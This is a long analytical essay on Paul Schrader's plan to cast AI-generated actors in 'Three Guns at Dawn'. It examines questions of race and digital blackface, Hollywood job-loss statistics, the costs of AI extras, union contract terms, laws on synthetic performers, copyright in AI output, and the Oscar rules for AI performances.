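He once made a similar argument himself. Studios were wary of *Blue Collar* because two of its three leads were Black. They would have preferred one, but Schrader refused. He told AnOther that a single Black character would have to be good and therefore boring, but with two he could make them both "part-good, part-bad". *Three Guns at Dawn* has three Black leads, and he describes all of them as "bad guys". An actor could reasonably have asked him why they weren't part-good too. The script may answer that better than Schrader's summary does, but it isn't public.

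### Cultural appropriation and "digital blackface"

In 2023 Schrader worried much more about who should make this film. He told AnOther that he wouldn't direct it. By December, Fuqua wanted him to, and he was torn. He told Le Monde, in The Playlist's translation, that when he made *Blue Collar* there were few Black filmmakers, and just putting Black people in leading roles counted as progress. Now there were hundreds of Black filmmakers, he said, so it would "undoubtedly be more appropriate" to direct the film with one of them. World of Reel translates this more mildly as "it would be better".

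Schrader complained that some people no longer thought Bradley Cooper had the right to play a Jewish or gay character. He pointed out that men had played women and Black characters in Shakespeare's day, and asked, "Where was the problem?"

At that time the film had a Black producer, three parts for Black actors and perhaps a future Black co-director. By September 2026 the producer, Fuqua, had left and Schrader planned to give the parts to AI actors. Donaldson says Fuqua dropped out when Schrader committed to AI, which would make his departure another refusal, but in Schrader's account Fuqua left first. Using AI doesn't prevent Schrader from hiring the co-director he wanted in 2023. A co-director could object to a scene as Swindell did, and with more authority.

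His Othello example is awkward because white actors played the part in dark make-up for centuries. White performers in nineteenth-century American minstrel shows blackened their faces to play crude caricatures of Black people, a practice known as blackface. The term "digital blackface" extends the idea to non-Black people using a Black image or persona on a screen. The writer Lauren Michele Jackson popularized the term with a 2017 essay about white people who post clips of Black people to express exaggerated emotions.

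Part of this fits Schrader's plan, assuming the brothers are still Black. A white director would control everything that three apparently Black men say and do, and no Black actor would appear on screen. It is harder to tell whether the brothers are caricatures. Three Black brothers who are all violent criminals match an old stereotype, but Schrader has written about guilty and violent men for fifty years, and most of them have been white. Blackface is also a kind of performance, so a white novelist who invents a Black character isn't wearing it. Typing a description into a video model is closer to writing than to acting.

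How well the term "digital blackface" fits would depend on how Schrader makes the film. It would be an almost literal description if a white performer acted out the brothers' scenes for software to convert, as Eline van der Velden has done for Tilly Norwood. It would fit much less well if Schrader hired three Black actors to supply the voices. They wouldn't need to be bankable, but they would have to read the script and agree to take part.

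## Whether the jobs are gone

When Schrader said "Those jobs are gone, babe", American film and video production had already lost more than a third of its jobs, falling from a peak of 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). Schrader was right that many jobs had gone, but he was answering a question about AI, and most of them disappeared before AI could do the work.

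### Which jobs, and what counts as gone

Schrader could have meant the jobs of lead actors, background actors, crew, visual effects artists, writers or the readers who assess scripts for studios. "Gone" can also mean several things. For readers, it could mean that software can do their task, since Schrader says AI is now better than average at their reports. A good demonstration would be enough to prove that. A studio might still keep its readers to check the software's reports at a lower fee per script, which only figures on their earnings would reveal. If the studio dismisses them, payroll counts should show the loss. If a new company never hires any readers, the statistics won't show a loss, so someone has to estimate how many it would have hired without AI.

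Two years ago visual effects artists seemed more likely than actors to lose work to AI. *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a Hollywood Reporter article from December 2024, explains why executives wanted to use AI for effects. A two-hour film has about 173,000 frames, and artists often work on every frame in a shot. Most effects companies have no union, and studios already send much of the work abroad for the tax credits. Jim Geduldick, who worked on Robert Zemeckis's *Here*, accepted that a film might no longer need a 300-person effects team but thought it would still need "a dedicated set of artists".

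The official figures can't be used to test predictions about particular jobs like these. They count everyone on a production company's payroll together, from actors to accountants, and leave out the self-employed. An extra who works one day in the pay period counts as one job, and so does a camera operator who works all of it, so the count could stay almost the same even if people worked far fewer days or earned much less.

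### Most of the losses came early

| Month | Jobs in US film and video production | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Last month before the pandemic closures |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Four months before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Recovery after the strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | |
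| July 2025 | 195,100 | Tilly Norwood's first appearance |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

More than half of the fall, 55,700 jobs, came in the three months to January 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and no studio could have replaced that many people with it by January. Nearly 36,000 of the jobs disappeared in a single month, so abruptly that part of the drop may reflect a change in how statisticians classified companies. Even without that drop, the timing doesn't suggest that AI was the cause, because about 94,000 of the 104,000 jobs had already gone by July 2025, when Tilly Norwood appeared in a two-minute sketch.

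More recent figures combine film with sound recording and include cinemas. That wider sector had 328,400 jobs in October 2026, according to a preliminary count by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19,600 (5.6%) fewer than a year earlier. Only about 3,000 of those losses came in the last six months. The monthly figures also fluctuate. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026) gave a first estimate of 321,700 jobs for that month. The sector is still shrinking, but more slowly than in 2023 or 2024. Because the count combines film and music, it doesn't show whether musicians were affected before actors, as Schrader claimed in the interview quoted by The A.V. Club.

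Los Angeles has done slightly worse than the country since 2022. Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*, cites a November county study that found an average of 92,454 film and television jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from the 2022 peak. Nationally, the average for production fell 31% between 2022 and 2025. Compared with 2019, though, both were down about 21%. If Los Angeles had mainly been losing work to Georgia or New Mexico, the national figure should have fallen less, so a lot of this work has either left the country or stopped.

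Location shooting in the Los Angeles area fell by 16.1% in 2025, to 19,694 days, according to *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*, an update from FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits there. FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026) reports a 3.3% year-on-year fall in the first quarter of 2026, and its *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) reports a 12.7% fall in the second. MyNewsLA's *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) gives 4,171 days for the third quarter, which brings the total for the first nine months to 14,003, about 7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. These figures exclude work on soundstages, so they can understate a recovery there.

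### What else was happening

The streaming boom ended. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to the county study. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* shows a decline within the county, from 228 scripted releases in 2022 to 157 two years later. Companies had hired for a level of production that most couldn't afford to sustain, so measuring from 2022 makes the job losses look larger. Measured from February 2020, the national loss is about 60,000 jobs instead of 104,000.

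The strikes followed, and production jobs fell by almost 48,000 between April and October 2023. Only about 29,000 had come back by the following February. The long stoppage gave studios a chance to decide which shows they could do without, but the strikes alone can't explain why jobs kept falling long after they ended.

Work also moved abroad. Several Hollywood unions commissioned a study of this, which Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* summarised in October 2026. The share of the major studios' films shot at least partly in the United States has fallen from 66% to 54%. The share of their cast and crew working on such films has fallen further, from 72% to 43%, so the films that left probably had large crews. For television, the share of cast and crew fell from 86% to 58%. The unions want subsidies to bring work home, so they have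 a reason to stress this cause, but the county study also found it important. Its analysts attribute more than three-quarters of a 52% fall in Los Angeles film production since 2019 to lost market share.

That leaves at most about 13 percentage points for everything else, including AI. But the calculation only covers how much got made, so a film that stays in Los Angeles but replaces half its effects team would still count as made there. Migration also can't explain everything. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, describes production spending as falling internationally, and Luminate (2026), an entertainment data company, found many hubs outside Los Angeles struggling too.

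Mergers are likely to bring more job losses. A separate study estimated that Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery puts about 2,495 jobs at risk in Greater Los Angeles, and about 6,000 worldwide. Hall reports that most are in areas such as corporate departments and technology, so few are jobs an AI actor would take.

### How much of this is AI

Nobody has a good estimate of how many creative jobs AI has eliminated. The economics writer Joseph Politano tried to produce one in September in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). He counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, roughly half of them in film and sound recording. He called proving AI's exact share "extremely difficult", partly because media companies are reluctant to discuss using it. They fear a public backlash and need to protect their copyrights.

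Politano compared industries. If AI is causing job losses, they should appear in work that can be delivered as a digital file but not in work that people attend in person. He found that every digital part of the arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment was "still growing at a healthy pace", and he considered this perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence.

The comparison is sensible, but the October figures weaken it. Employment fell 2% over the year in performing arts and spectator sports, and 1.5% in amusements, gambling and recreation. Both declines were smaller than film's. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of YouTube, which takes viewers from television but not from concerts. And telecommunications, where AI actors don't compete for jobs, lost 5.9% of its jobs in the same year, slightly more than film did. Cloud Y (2026) argues in *ChatGPT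 and Tech Jobs* that payroll data for the whole information sector don't support the popular view that ChatGPT is to blame for job losses.

Two days later, Wilkins (2026) repeated the 200,000 figure without Politano's caution in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*. Hannan (2026) makes a similar but milder inference in *AI & the Film Industry*, placing the 35% fall in production jobs right after the crew union's principles on AI, as if those principles had failed to prevent it. In its own account of that fall, the Bureau mentions the pandemic and the strikes but not AI.

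AI has probably caused only a small share of the job losses so far. A rough upper limit comes from assuming that it caused every loss since July 2025 and none before. Production lost 9,900 jobs between then and February 2026, less than a tenth of the total since the peak. Even the 19,600 jobs lost across the wider film and sound sector in the year to October would be less than a fifth of that total. AI could also have caused some of the earlier losses, since chatbots could write script notes from 2023 and a studio may stop hiring because of what it expects software to do. But offshoring and mergers surely account for many of the recent losses.

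In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics, using a survey of 300 entertainment executives, predicted that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years, some 118,500 of them in film, television and animation. Production employment then fell by 45,000 in two years from all causes. The forecast covered a broader group of workers, and "disrupt" included jobs that would merge or change, so the smaller drop doesn't prove it wrong. Read as a forecast of layoffs, though, it was far too high. Politano's similar figure of 200,000 doesn't confirm the forecast, because his count starts more than a year before it and includes newspapers and book publishing. CVL Economics also worked on the county study, which attributes the decline mostly to lost market share.

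Chinese microdramas are much stronger evidence for Schrader's view. AI took over this whole branch of screen drama within a year, and people now act in only a small minority of titles. Still, this may reflect jobs never created rather than jobs lost, because companies may be making vastly more serials than they ever could with actors. To know how many actors lost work, we would need the number of serials with human casts before and after AI took over.

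### Two hundred extras for three days

Extras should be the easiest performers to replace. They have no lines, viewers rarely look at any one of them for long, and a face that changes between shots hardly matters in a crowd. At AI on the Lot, Schrader, who had watched *Wicked* on a plane, wondered why studios give extras $180 a day "when they look so plastic anyway", according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*. He added that productions have to clothe them, feed them and listen to them complain about the heat.

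His figure is a little low for a union film, where the minimum for a general background actor was $224 a day in the last year of the 2023 contract. At $225 a day, the cost of 200 people for three days might look like this. Everything except the wage is an assumption.

| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 days of work at $225 | $135,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 30% of wages | $40,500 |
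| Clothing | $100 a person | $20,000 |
| Food | $35 a person a day | $21,000 |
| Supervision | 8 assistants at $400 a day | $9,600 |
| Total | | $226,100 |

That is about $377 a person a day. Schrader is right that the wage is only part of the cost. At his rate of $180, the total would be $191,000.

If the scene needs 30 five-second crowd shots, or two and a half minutes of footage, the software would cost $22,500 at the rate paid for Higgsfield's celebrity film, or a few hundred dollars at the rate for the Val Kilmer film. Two effects artists working on the shots for four weeks at $600 a day would add $24,000. The generated crowd would then cost about $24,000 to $47,000, which is 80–90% less than the human crowd. The human crowd would be cheaper only if the artists had to spend more than 330 days fixing mistakes.

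But few productions would hire all 200. Filmmakers have been faking crowds for decades, and *Gladiator* (2000) filled most of its Colosseum with computer-generated spectators. A director could hire 40 people, film them in several positions and have artists copy them into the empty space. The 40 extras would cost about $45,000, and the same $24,000 for artists would bring the total to $69,000. AI would save only $23,000 to $45,000 of that. It would also eliminate the last 40 jobs, which go to extras who work near the camera. These extras have to get out of the star's way, laugh at the right moment or pick up a dropped glass, which is harder to do with software than filling the back rows.

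Kevin O'Leary, the investor and television personality who acted in *Marty Supreme*, argued in October 2025 that AI extras could save millions of dollars. On these assumptions, a production could save $2 million only if it would otherwise have spent that much on extras, which would pay for around 5,300 days of work, such as 150 people for 35 days. Some big period films might use that many, but a crime film about three brothers would use far fewer.

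The clear examples of productions that have made the switch, such as *Hell Grind* and *Sanxingdui*, have no human performers at all. *Sanxingdui* is the better example because an established studio like Bona would normally hire extras. Ordinary films that kept their stars but openly generated their crowds are much harder to find. Union contracts restrict the practice for producers who have signed them, and the reticence Politano describes would keep other cases out of the news. Extra work at $180 a day doesn't provide much of a living, so some of the damage may be people getting eight days' work a year instead of twenty, which would barely affect employment counts.

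### Whether cheaper films mean more work

The usual reply is that lower costs will lead to more films, and that more films will need people. Ben Affleck said in 2024 that cheaper production would help people who want to make films like *Good Will Hunting*. Michael Burns, vice chairman of the studio Lionsgate, expected savings on effects and landscapes to allow studios to make films that "might not have otherwise been greenlit".

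A real example is *Here*, which follows Tom Hanks's character from high school to old age and used AI to make him look younger wherever a scene required it. Geduldick said the film couldn't have been made without the technology because older effects would have cost too much. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim about the cost is plausible. Miramax financed the film for $45 million, and it employed a full cast and crew. The AI altered the faces of human actors, though, so the film is much better evidence for hybrid performances than for Schrader's plan.

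The streaming boom is a less encouraging precedent. Between 2019 and 2022 the number of American streaming series more than doubled, but average employment in production rose by only about 15%. By 2025 there were still 59% more series than in 2019, but 21% fewer American production jobs. This was partly because streaming series replaced some ordinary television, which these figures leave out, and partly because work went abroad. AI had little to do with the decline in jobs.

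AI films vary enormously in how much work they provide. *Hell Grind* took 15 people two weeks, or 30 person-weeks of work. If an ordinary independent film employs 60 people for ten weeks, it would take 20 films like *Hell Grind* to replace the work lost with one conventional film. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* employed about 31 people for a year, or more than 1,600 person-weeks. An ambitious AI film can therefore provide as much work as a conventional one, but the work goes mostly to artists and technicians at computers, and none goes to drivers, caterers, carpenters or extras.

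Cheap production can also lower prices. Politano compares AI with file-sharing, which made recorded music so easy to copy that a month's access to nearly all of it now costs as much as one Metallica album did in 2000. Musicians kept recording, but many came to depend on concerts for their income. Film actors can't take a film on tour, and viewers won't have more time to watch films even if they have twenty times as many to choose from.

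Some evidence from Los Angeles points the other way. Among American wide-release films with budgets under $20 million, the county's share was 12.3% in 2022–2025, up from 8.3% in the three years before. It gained in no other budget range. These figures don't count jobs, and the later period began before AI could have made those films cheaper. But they suggest that small films keep local crews in work when large ones leave.

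Schrader doesn't seem to believe that new jobs will make up for the old ones, at least for people starting out. In one speech, he warned young filmmakers that they would have to find another way and asked what film schools were for. If he ran one, he said, he would "hire a bunch of techies", because showing students old films wouldn't keep them there. This is surprising, since he learned to make films largely by watching Bresson. But the difficulty he sees is real, because people often get into the business by reading scripts, assisting on a set or standing in a crowd, and AI already threatens two of those three jobs.

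Some young filmmakers, such as Kane Parsons and Zack London, built an audience online before they made a feature, and didn't have to wait for a studio to hire them as assistants. They are exceptions, as successful directors have always been, and building an audience online isn't much help to a make-up artist. The county study found that 67 of the 114 creator, podcast and digital media companies it examined are based in Los Angeles County, so that business may offer ordinary jobs too.

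The county also recommends training workers for "emerging sectors such as micro and vertical dramas". Adam Fowler of CVL Economics says that lower-budget and digital formats use the same crews, stages and suppliers as film and television. That is true only as long as people film these dramas. In China, which makes far more of them than Los Angeles does, people mostly no longer film them.

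## Whether AI actors can be stopped

American film actors are protected by a union contract, which Chinese actors did not have when AI took over microdramas. Since 2023 the American actors have also had help from state legislators, the Copyright Office and the organisers of the Oscars. Schrader thinks none of this will matter. He told The Hollywood Reporter "you can't stop it", and during the later row over race, Giacomazzo reported that Schrader still believed Hollywood could not stop generative AI from replacing jobs.

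Schrader assumes that the technology will keep improving, that producers who refuse it will lose to those who use it, and that no contract, law or boycott can change the outcome. The last claim doesn't follow from the first, though people often treat it as if it did.

The technology will very probably keep improving. Film unions have no power over the companies that develop video models, and those companies' customers in advertising and social media would keep paying if Hollywood stopped. When OpenAI shut down Sora, the producers of *Critterz* lost time, but other companies were still selling video models.

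Rules can still affect how people use a technology that keeps improving. Software can copy a real star about as well as it can invent a new face, and it works without anyone's permission. Yet Higgsfield licensed the celebrity faces in *The Cully Hill Boys*, and the makers of the Val Kilmer film paid his estate. They may have done so out of decency or for publicity, but a producer who copies a famous face without permission can also expect a lawsuit.

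Musicians, who Schrader says are "getting hit first", fought a similar battle in the 1940s. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, because jukeboxes and radio stations were using records in place of live bands. The two largest record companies held out until November 1944. The union didn't stop recorded music from replacing many live musicians, but it won a royalty on each record, paid into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts.

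The record companies gave in because they needed musicians to make new records. Actors have the same leverage over studios, which still need them for nearly every film, but not over a producer who doesn't want any human actors.

### What the union contract requires

Under SAG-AFTRA's contract, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), a producer could use an AI actor without the union's consent but had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" meant that good-faith bargaining could end with no consideration at all. A producer who ignored the clause could face arbitration, but the arbitrator could award only money, so the union could not make the producer reshoot the scenes with a human or keep the film out of cinemas.

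The duty applied only if the AI actor played a human role for which the producer would otherwise have hired a performer under the contract. Studios could generate monsters and talking animals as before.

Extras got a firmer rule, which bars producers from using digital copies of extras to avoid hiring the number the contract covers for a scene. Producers may still use tiling, the old way of multiplying a small crowd. But the rule applies to copies of extras the producer has hired, so a crowd of invented people would have to come under the clause on AI actors, which refers to "performers". Elsewhere the contract mostly treats performers and extras as separate groups, so a studio could argue that it owes the union nothing for a generated crowd.

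The 2026 contract, which runs until June 30, 2030, sets stricter terms for producers. According to the Association of Talent Agents, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. They also state that they don't intend to put an AI actor in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also compare the AI actor with a digital replica, so showing that a live actor couldn't have filmed the role isn't enough if a consenting actor's replica could have done it.

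The promise about value only states what producers intend. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* places it in a memorandum of understanding and gives the same wording, that producers "do not intend" to use AI actors this way. A producer could say that it didn't intend to in May 2026 and changed its mind later. But the union can take violations to arbitration, and an arbitrator would probably reject an excuse that made the promise meaningless.

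It is also unclear what counts as value. The phrase is about value to the film, so the union will presumably argue that saving the producer money doesn't count. A studio could reply that the savings paid for a better final act.

The change in damages may matter more. Under the 2026 terms, an award can exceed what a human would have earned in the role, so a studio can't be sure how much it would owe if it lost a case. Before, it could treat the actor's fee as roughly the most it stood to lose, and an AI actor that cost less than the fee might have been worth the risk even if the studio lost.

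*SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that union leaders expect these terms to keep the use of AI actors minimal. Members approved the deal by a huge margin, but only about 19% of those eligible voted, so the result is weak evidence of whether most actors agree with their leaders. The terms are only five months old. None of the AI features that had reached an audience by early December came from a major American studio. The union would hope to see this, but poor ticket sales and weak copyright protection would also explain it.

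A studio that is paid to let an outside company train a publicly available AI system on its films must tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, including any payment to performers. That duty doesn't cover a studio that uses its own library to train a private model, which might produce very good AI actors.

Microdramas are the one kind of screen drama where AI actors have clearly won out over human ones. If the big studios move beyond experimenting with these serials, the union may ask to negotiate terms. If the talks fail, it may publish advice for actors negotiating on their own. Until then, performers in a studio's microdramas work under a looser agreement with no fixed minimum rates.

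### *Three Guns at Dawn* with and without a signatory

A signatory producer has signed SAG-AFTRA's agreement and is bound by it. The union's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) was a deal with the studios' alliance, which represented the producers named in two attachments. Other companies can sign separately, and most independent producers who want professional actors do, because the union forbids its members to work for anyone who hasn't signed.

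Suppose Netflix, a signatory, still owns Schrader's script and decides to make the film with generated faces and voices. All three brothers would be synthetic performers in human roles. Netflix would have to notify the union on schedule, bargain, and be ready to defend the extra value of using a synthetic performer instead of a human actor to play, for example, the policeman.

Schrader has said that AI actors needn't be bankable and that the technology interests him more than the story. Those remarks explain why AI suits him, but not why it would make the film better.

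Netflix's best argument might be that the clause doesn't apply, since it concerns roles that a human would otherwise play. By Schrader's account, the version with human actors had fallen through, so no actor was going to play the brothers. The union could cite his message to MovieMaker, in which he said he could have found Black actors, but not bankable ones. It could also argue that Netflix's reading would let any producer avoid the clause by offering a part only to stars who were sure to refuse it. The union seems to have the stronger case.

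If Netflix lost, the award would depend on which actors the arbitrator assumed would have played the roles. Their total pay might have ranged from the $90,000 estimated earlier for three unknown actors to millions for three stars. The 2026 terms allow an award above either figure.

If Netflix hired three actors to voice the brothers, the brothers would no longer count as synthetic performers, and the voice work would be an ordinary acting job under the contract. Netflix would owe the actors union rates, but it wouldn't have to notify the union about the brothers' faces or show that the faces added any value. If each actor recorded for three days instead of filming for 20, the production would provide nine days of acting work instead of the 60 it might have provided.

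If a new company that hasn't signed with the actors' union makes the film, it can generate all three brothers without telling anyone or paying anything. Schrader may need the company to sign with the writers' and directors' unions, which, like the actors' union, restrict whom their members can work for, but those agreements protect writers and directors, not actors. The company would also need the rights to the script, so if Netflix still owns it, Schrader would still have to deal with a signatory.

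If Schrader wanted even one union actor, say to play the brothers' mother, the company would have to sign with the union, and the contract's rules on synthetic performers would then cover her AI sons as well. The union's terms are therefore strictest for a producer who mixes human and AI actors and don't apply to one who hires no actors. This is a strange result for a contract meant to favour human performance, though a union can only bargain with employers.

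### Laws that mostly protect real people

Most of the new laws protect people from having their faces and voices copied, so they don't apply to an AI actor that isn't copied from a real person.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Does it reach an AI actor who copies nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's synthetic performer law | In force since June 9, 2026 | Advertisements | Yes, but advertisements for films are mostly exempt |
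| California's AB 2602 | In force since January 2025 | Contracts for digital replicas of performers | No |
| California's AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Digital replicas of dead people | No |
| The federal NO FAKES bill | Blocked in the Senate on September 30 | Digital replicas of anyone | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Hidden marks in generated video, and disclosure of deepfakes | Yes for the marks, usually not for deepfakes |

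New York's law is the only one of these written with AI actors in mind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that advertisers must "conspicuously disclose" a synthetic performer. The law defines the term much as the union's contract does, but without the contract's condition about the voice, so an advertiser would have to label Tilly Norwood even if a human spoke her lines.

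The law applies to any advertisement that reaches people in New York, wherever the advertiser is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each one after that. Twenty violations would cost $96,000, which would hurt a small business but hardly affect a large one. The label may be the greater deterrent, since some viewers think less of work once they know AI made it. The law doesn't stop anyone from using an AI actor, and Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated ‘synthetic performers’* (2026) reports that the governor's office presented it as a way to improve transparency.

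The disclosure requirement for synthetic performers in advertisements would barely affect Schrader. Advertisements for films and other expressive works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). A trailer showing the three brothers trying to kill one another would need no label. If Schrader licensed the corrupt policeman for a beer advertisement, the brewer would have to disclose that the character was a synthetic performer.

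New York was still the only state with such a law when ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* described its start in June, though a similar bill was pending in California.

California's existing laws deal with replicas of real performers. Under AB 2602, a producer can't enforce a contract term that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person if the term doesn't describe the use reasonably clearly and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. AB 1836 lets a dead performer's heirs sue for at least $10,000 over a replica made without their consent, which gives producers a reason to ask a family like Kilmer's first. Both laws apply only if people can readily identify the person copied, so they would matter to Schrader only if one of the brothers looked or sounded like a real person.

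The NO FAKES bill would extend this protection to everyone in the country. According to S&P Global (2026), it would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness, and make people who distribute unauthorised replicas and platforms that knowingly host them liable. Hollywood, the record industry and large technology firms support it. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on June 18, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

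Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on September 30, reopening a quarrel with Blackburn over how to regulate AI. The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill will have to start again if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Even if the bill passes, it won't cover *Three Guns at Dawn*, and it might encourage similar films. The more a producer has to pay to copy a real actor, the more attractive an invented one becomes. The 2026 union contract has a similar effect, because producers must now pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (the payments actors receive when a film is shown again), to use a replica that an actor already owns. These are sensible protections for actors whom producers want to copy, but they don't help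 an unknown actor who loses a part to an invented face.

The EU's AI Act applies more widely because part of it covers videos regardless of whom they depict. Article 50 requires companies that provide video generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on sale in August get a few extra months to comply. If Schrader used a compliant generator, every shot of the brothers would carry such a mark. Audiences wouldn't see it, but a broadcaster or a festival could check for it.

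Whoever uses the generator has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The story's three brothers are invented and don't resemble existing persons. But the story is set in South Central Los Angeles, and a convincing generated copy of a real street there might count as a deepfake.

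Article 50 of the EU AI Act would have mild consequences for the film. For an obviously fictional work, the filmmaker need only disclose the generated content in a way that doesn't spoil the film, and a line in the credits might be enough. Fines for breaking the article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but small companies face whichever is lower. For a production company with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum would be €60,000.

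So far these laws have made producers pay for copying real people and required labels on some advertisements. None of them would delay *Three Guns at Dawn*, but that is because legislators have hardly tried to restrict AI actors in films. It is poor evidence that they couldn't. New York, for example, defined a synthetic performer in law but chose to exempt film advertising.

### Who would own the brothers

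American copyright protects only what a human creates, so Schrader could own the copyright in *Three Guns at Dawn* and still have no right to stop others from using the faces of his AI leading men. This may be a bigger obstacle to AI actors than any of the laws about them.

In the leading case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, reasoning that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, the length of a copyright depends on the author's life, and the author's heirs can inherit rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

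Thaler's case was extreme because he said that no human had created the picture. Almost any film made with AI has some human contribution, and the Copyright Office dealt with such works in a January 2025 report. It concluded that a written prompt, however detailed, doesn't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. Rerunning the prompt or picking the best result doesn't make them the author either. The Office had already refused to register a prize-winning image whose maker said he had used at least 624 prompts.

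People can own what they add themselves. If someone feeds in a drawing and it is still visible in the result, they keep their rights in the drawing. They can also own their changes to generated material and their creative selection and arrangement of it. The Office gave the example of a film with AI-generated effects. Copyright can protect the film as a whole even if it doesn't protect the effects separately.

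In the kitchen scene described earlier, Schrader chose 24 shots from 240 takes of the policeman and the drug dealer. He (or Netflix) would own the dialogue, because a human wrote it, and he would own the way he put the 24 shots together. If he made a shot only by describing what he wanted, he probably wouldn't own it, apart from the lines spoken in it. A silent close-up would therefore have the least protection, and anyone could copy five seconds of the dealer staring across the table and put them in a music video.

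The AI actors' faces also have little legal protection. Copyright can protect a distinctive character in a script, so a rival couldn't make a sequel about the same three brothers without permission. But the rival could give the policeman's face to an unrelated character in another film. Schrader couldn't rely on an actor's right to control his own likeness, because the face doesn't belong to a real actor. He might register a character's name and image as a trademark, but that would help mainly if someone used them to sell things.

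American copyright law fits poorly with the idea that Schrader is a "pixelator" who sculpts a performance. A director who rejects forty versions of a glance has made real artistic choices, but under that law those choices don't make him its author. He would have a better claim if he changed the chosen version himself, or if he acted out the glance and his own expression came through on the policeman's face. The Copyright Office left room to reconsider if future tools give people enough control.

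Applicants for copyright registration have to identify the AI-generated parts of a film if they are more than trivial. Filmmakers may be tempted to hide how much they generated with AI, but doing so could put the registration at risk, and American owners need a registration before they can sue over copying.

Copyright rules for AI-generated work differ between countries. In 2023 a Beijing court found that a man who had adjusted his prompts and settings owned the copyright in the resulting picture of a young woman. Schrader might therefore have stronger rights in parts of his film in China than in the United States.

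Copyright law hasn't prevented anyone from making an AI film, but it makes the film worth less to a buyer who wants exclusive rights. The loss is greatest for the kind of AI star Schrader predicts, because a studio would want to use him for years, sell toys of him and stop everyone else from doing the same. Imperfect ownership may not matter for a $2,000 film, but it gives a studio spending $50 million a good reason to include humans. Amazon's Albert Cheng has already given copyright as one of his reasons for including them.

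### No Oscar for the policeman

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences now considers an acting role for an Oscar only if the role appears in the film's legal billing and a human demonstrably performed it with their consent. The Academy announced this rule in May 2026 for the March 2027 ceremony. A year earlier, it had said only that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances.

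None of the three brothers could be nominated if software generated the whole performance. Kilmer couldn't be nominated either, because he never performed his scenes. If an actor's movements and voice controlled a generated face, the Academy would have to decide whether the human had given the performance, and it can ask the filmmakers for details.

The film could still compete for a writing Oscar, because the Academy also requires screenplays to have human authors and Schrader wrote this one. *The Collection Agency* would be ineligible if its final script included ChatGPT's work. Schrader's only Oscar nomination so far was for writing *First Reformed*.

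An acting Oscar benefits the actor who wins it and the distributor, who can use it to advertise the film. AI actors don't benefit from winning, and most films get no nominations, so the rule will prevent few films with AI actors. It may matter more for small, serious dramas, which often rely on an acting campaign to find an audience. *Three Guns at Dawn* is such a film, or at least a crime film by a director known for such dramas.

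### Whether refusing means losing

Schrader's argument also depends on competition between producers. Even if unions and governments could restrict AI actors, producers might have to use them to survive, because those who refused would have higher costs than their rivals.

Whether AI actors can be stopped depends on whether audiences will accept them in place of human ones. Audiences evidently do in microdramas, where producers who insist on human actors would now compete with much cheaper AI serials. In cinemas, the evidence so far favours human actors. *Sanxingdui*, which had none, earned back a fraction of its budget, while *Backrooms* and *Obsession* were hits with human casts and modest budgets.

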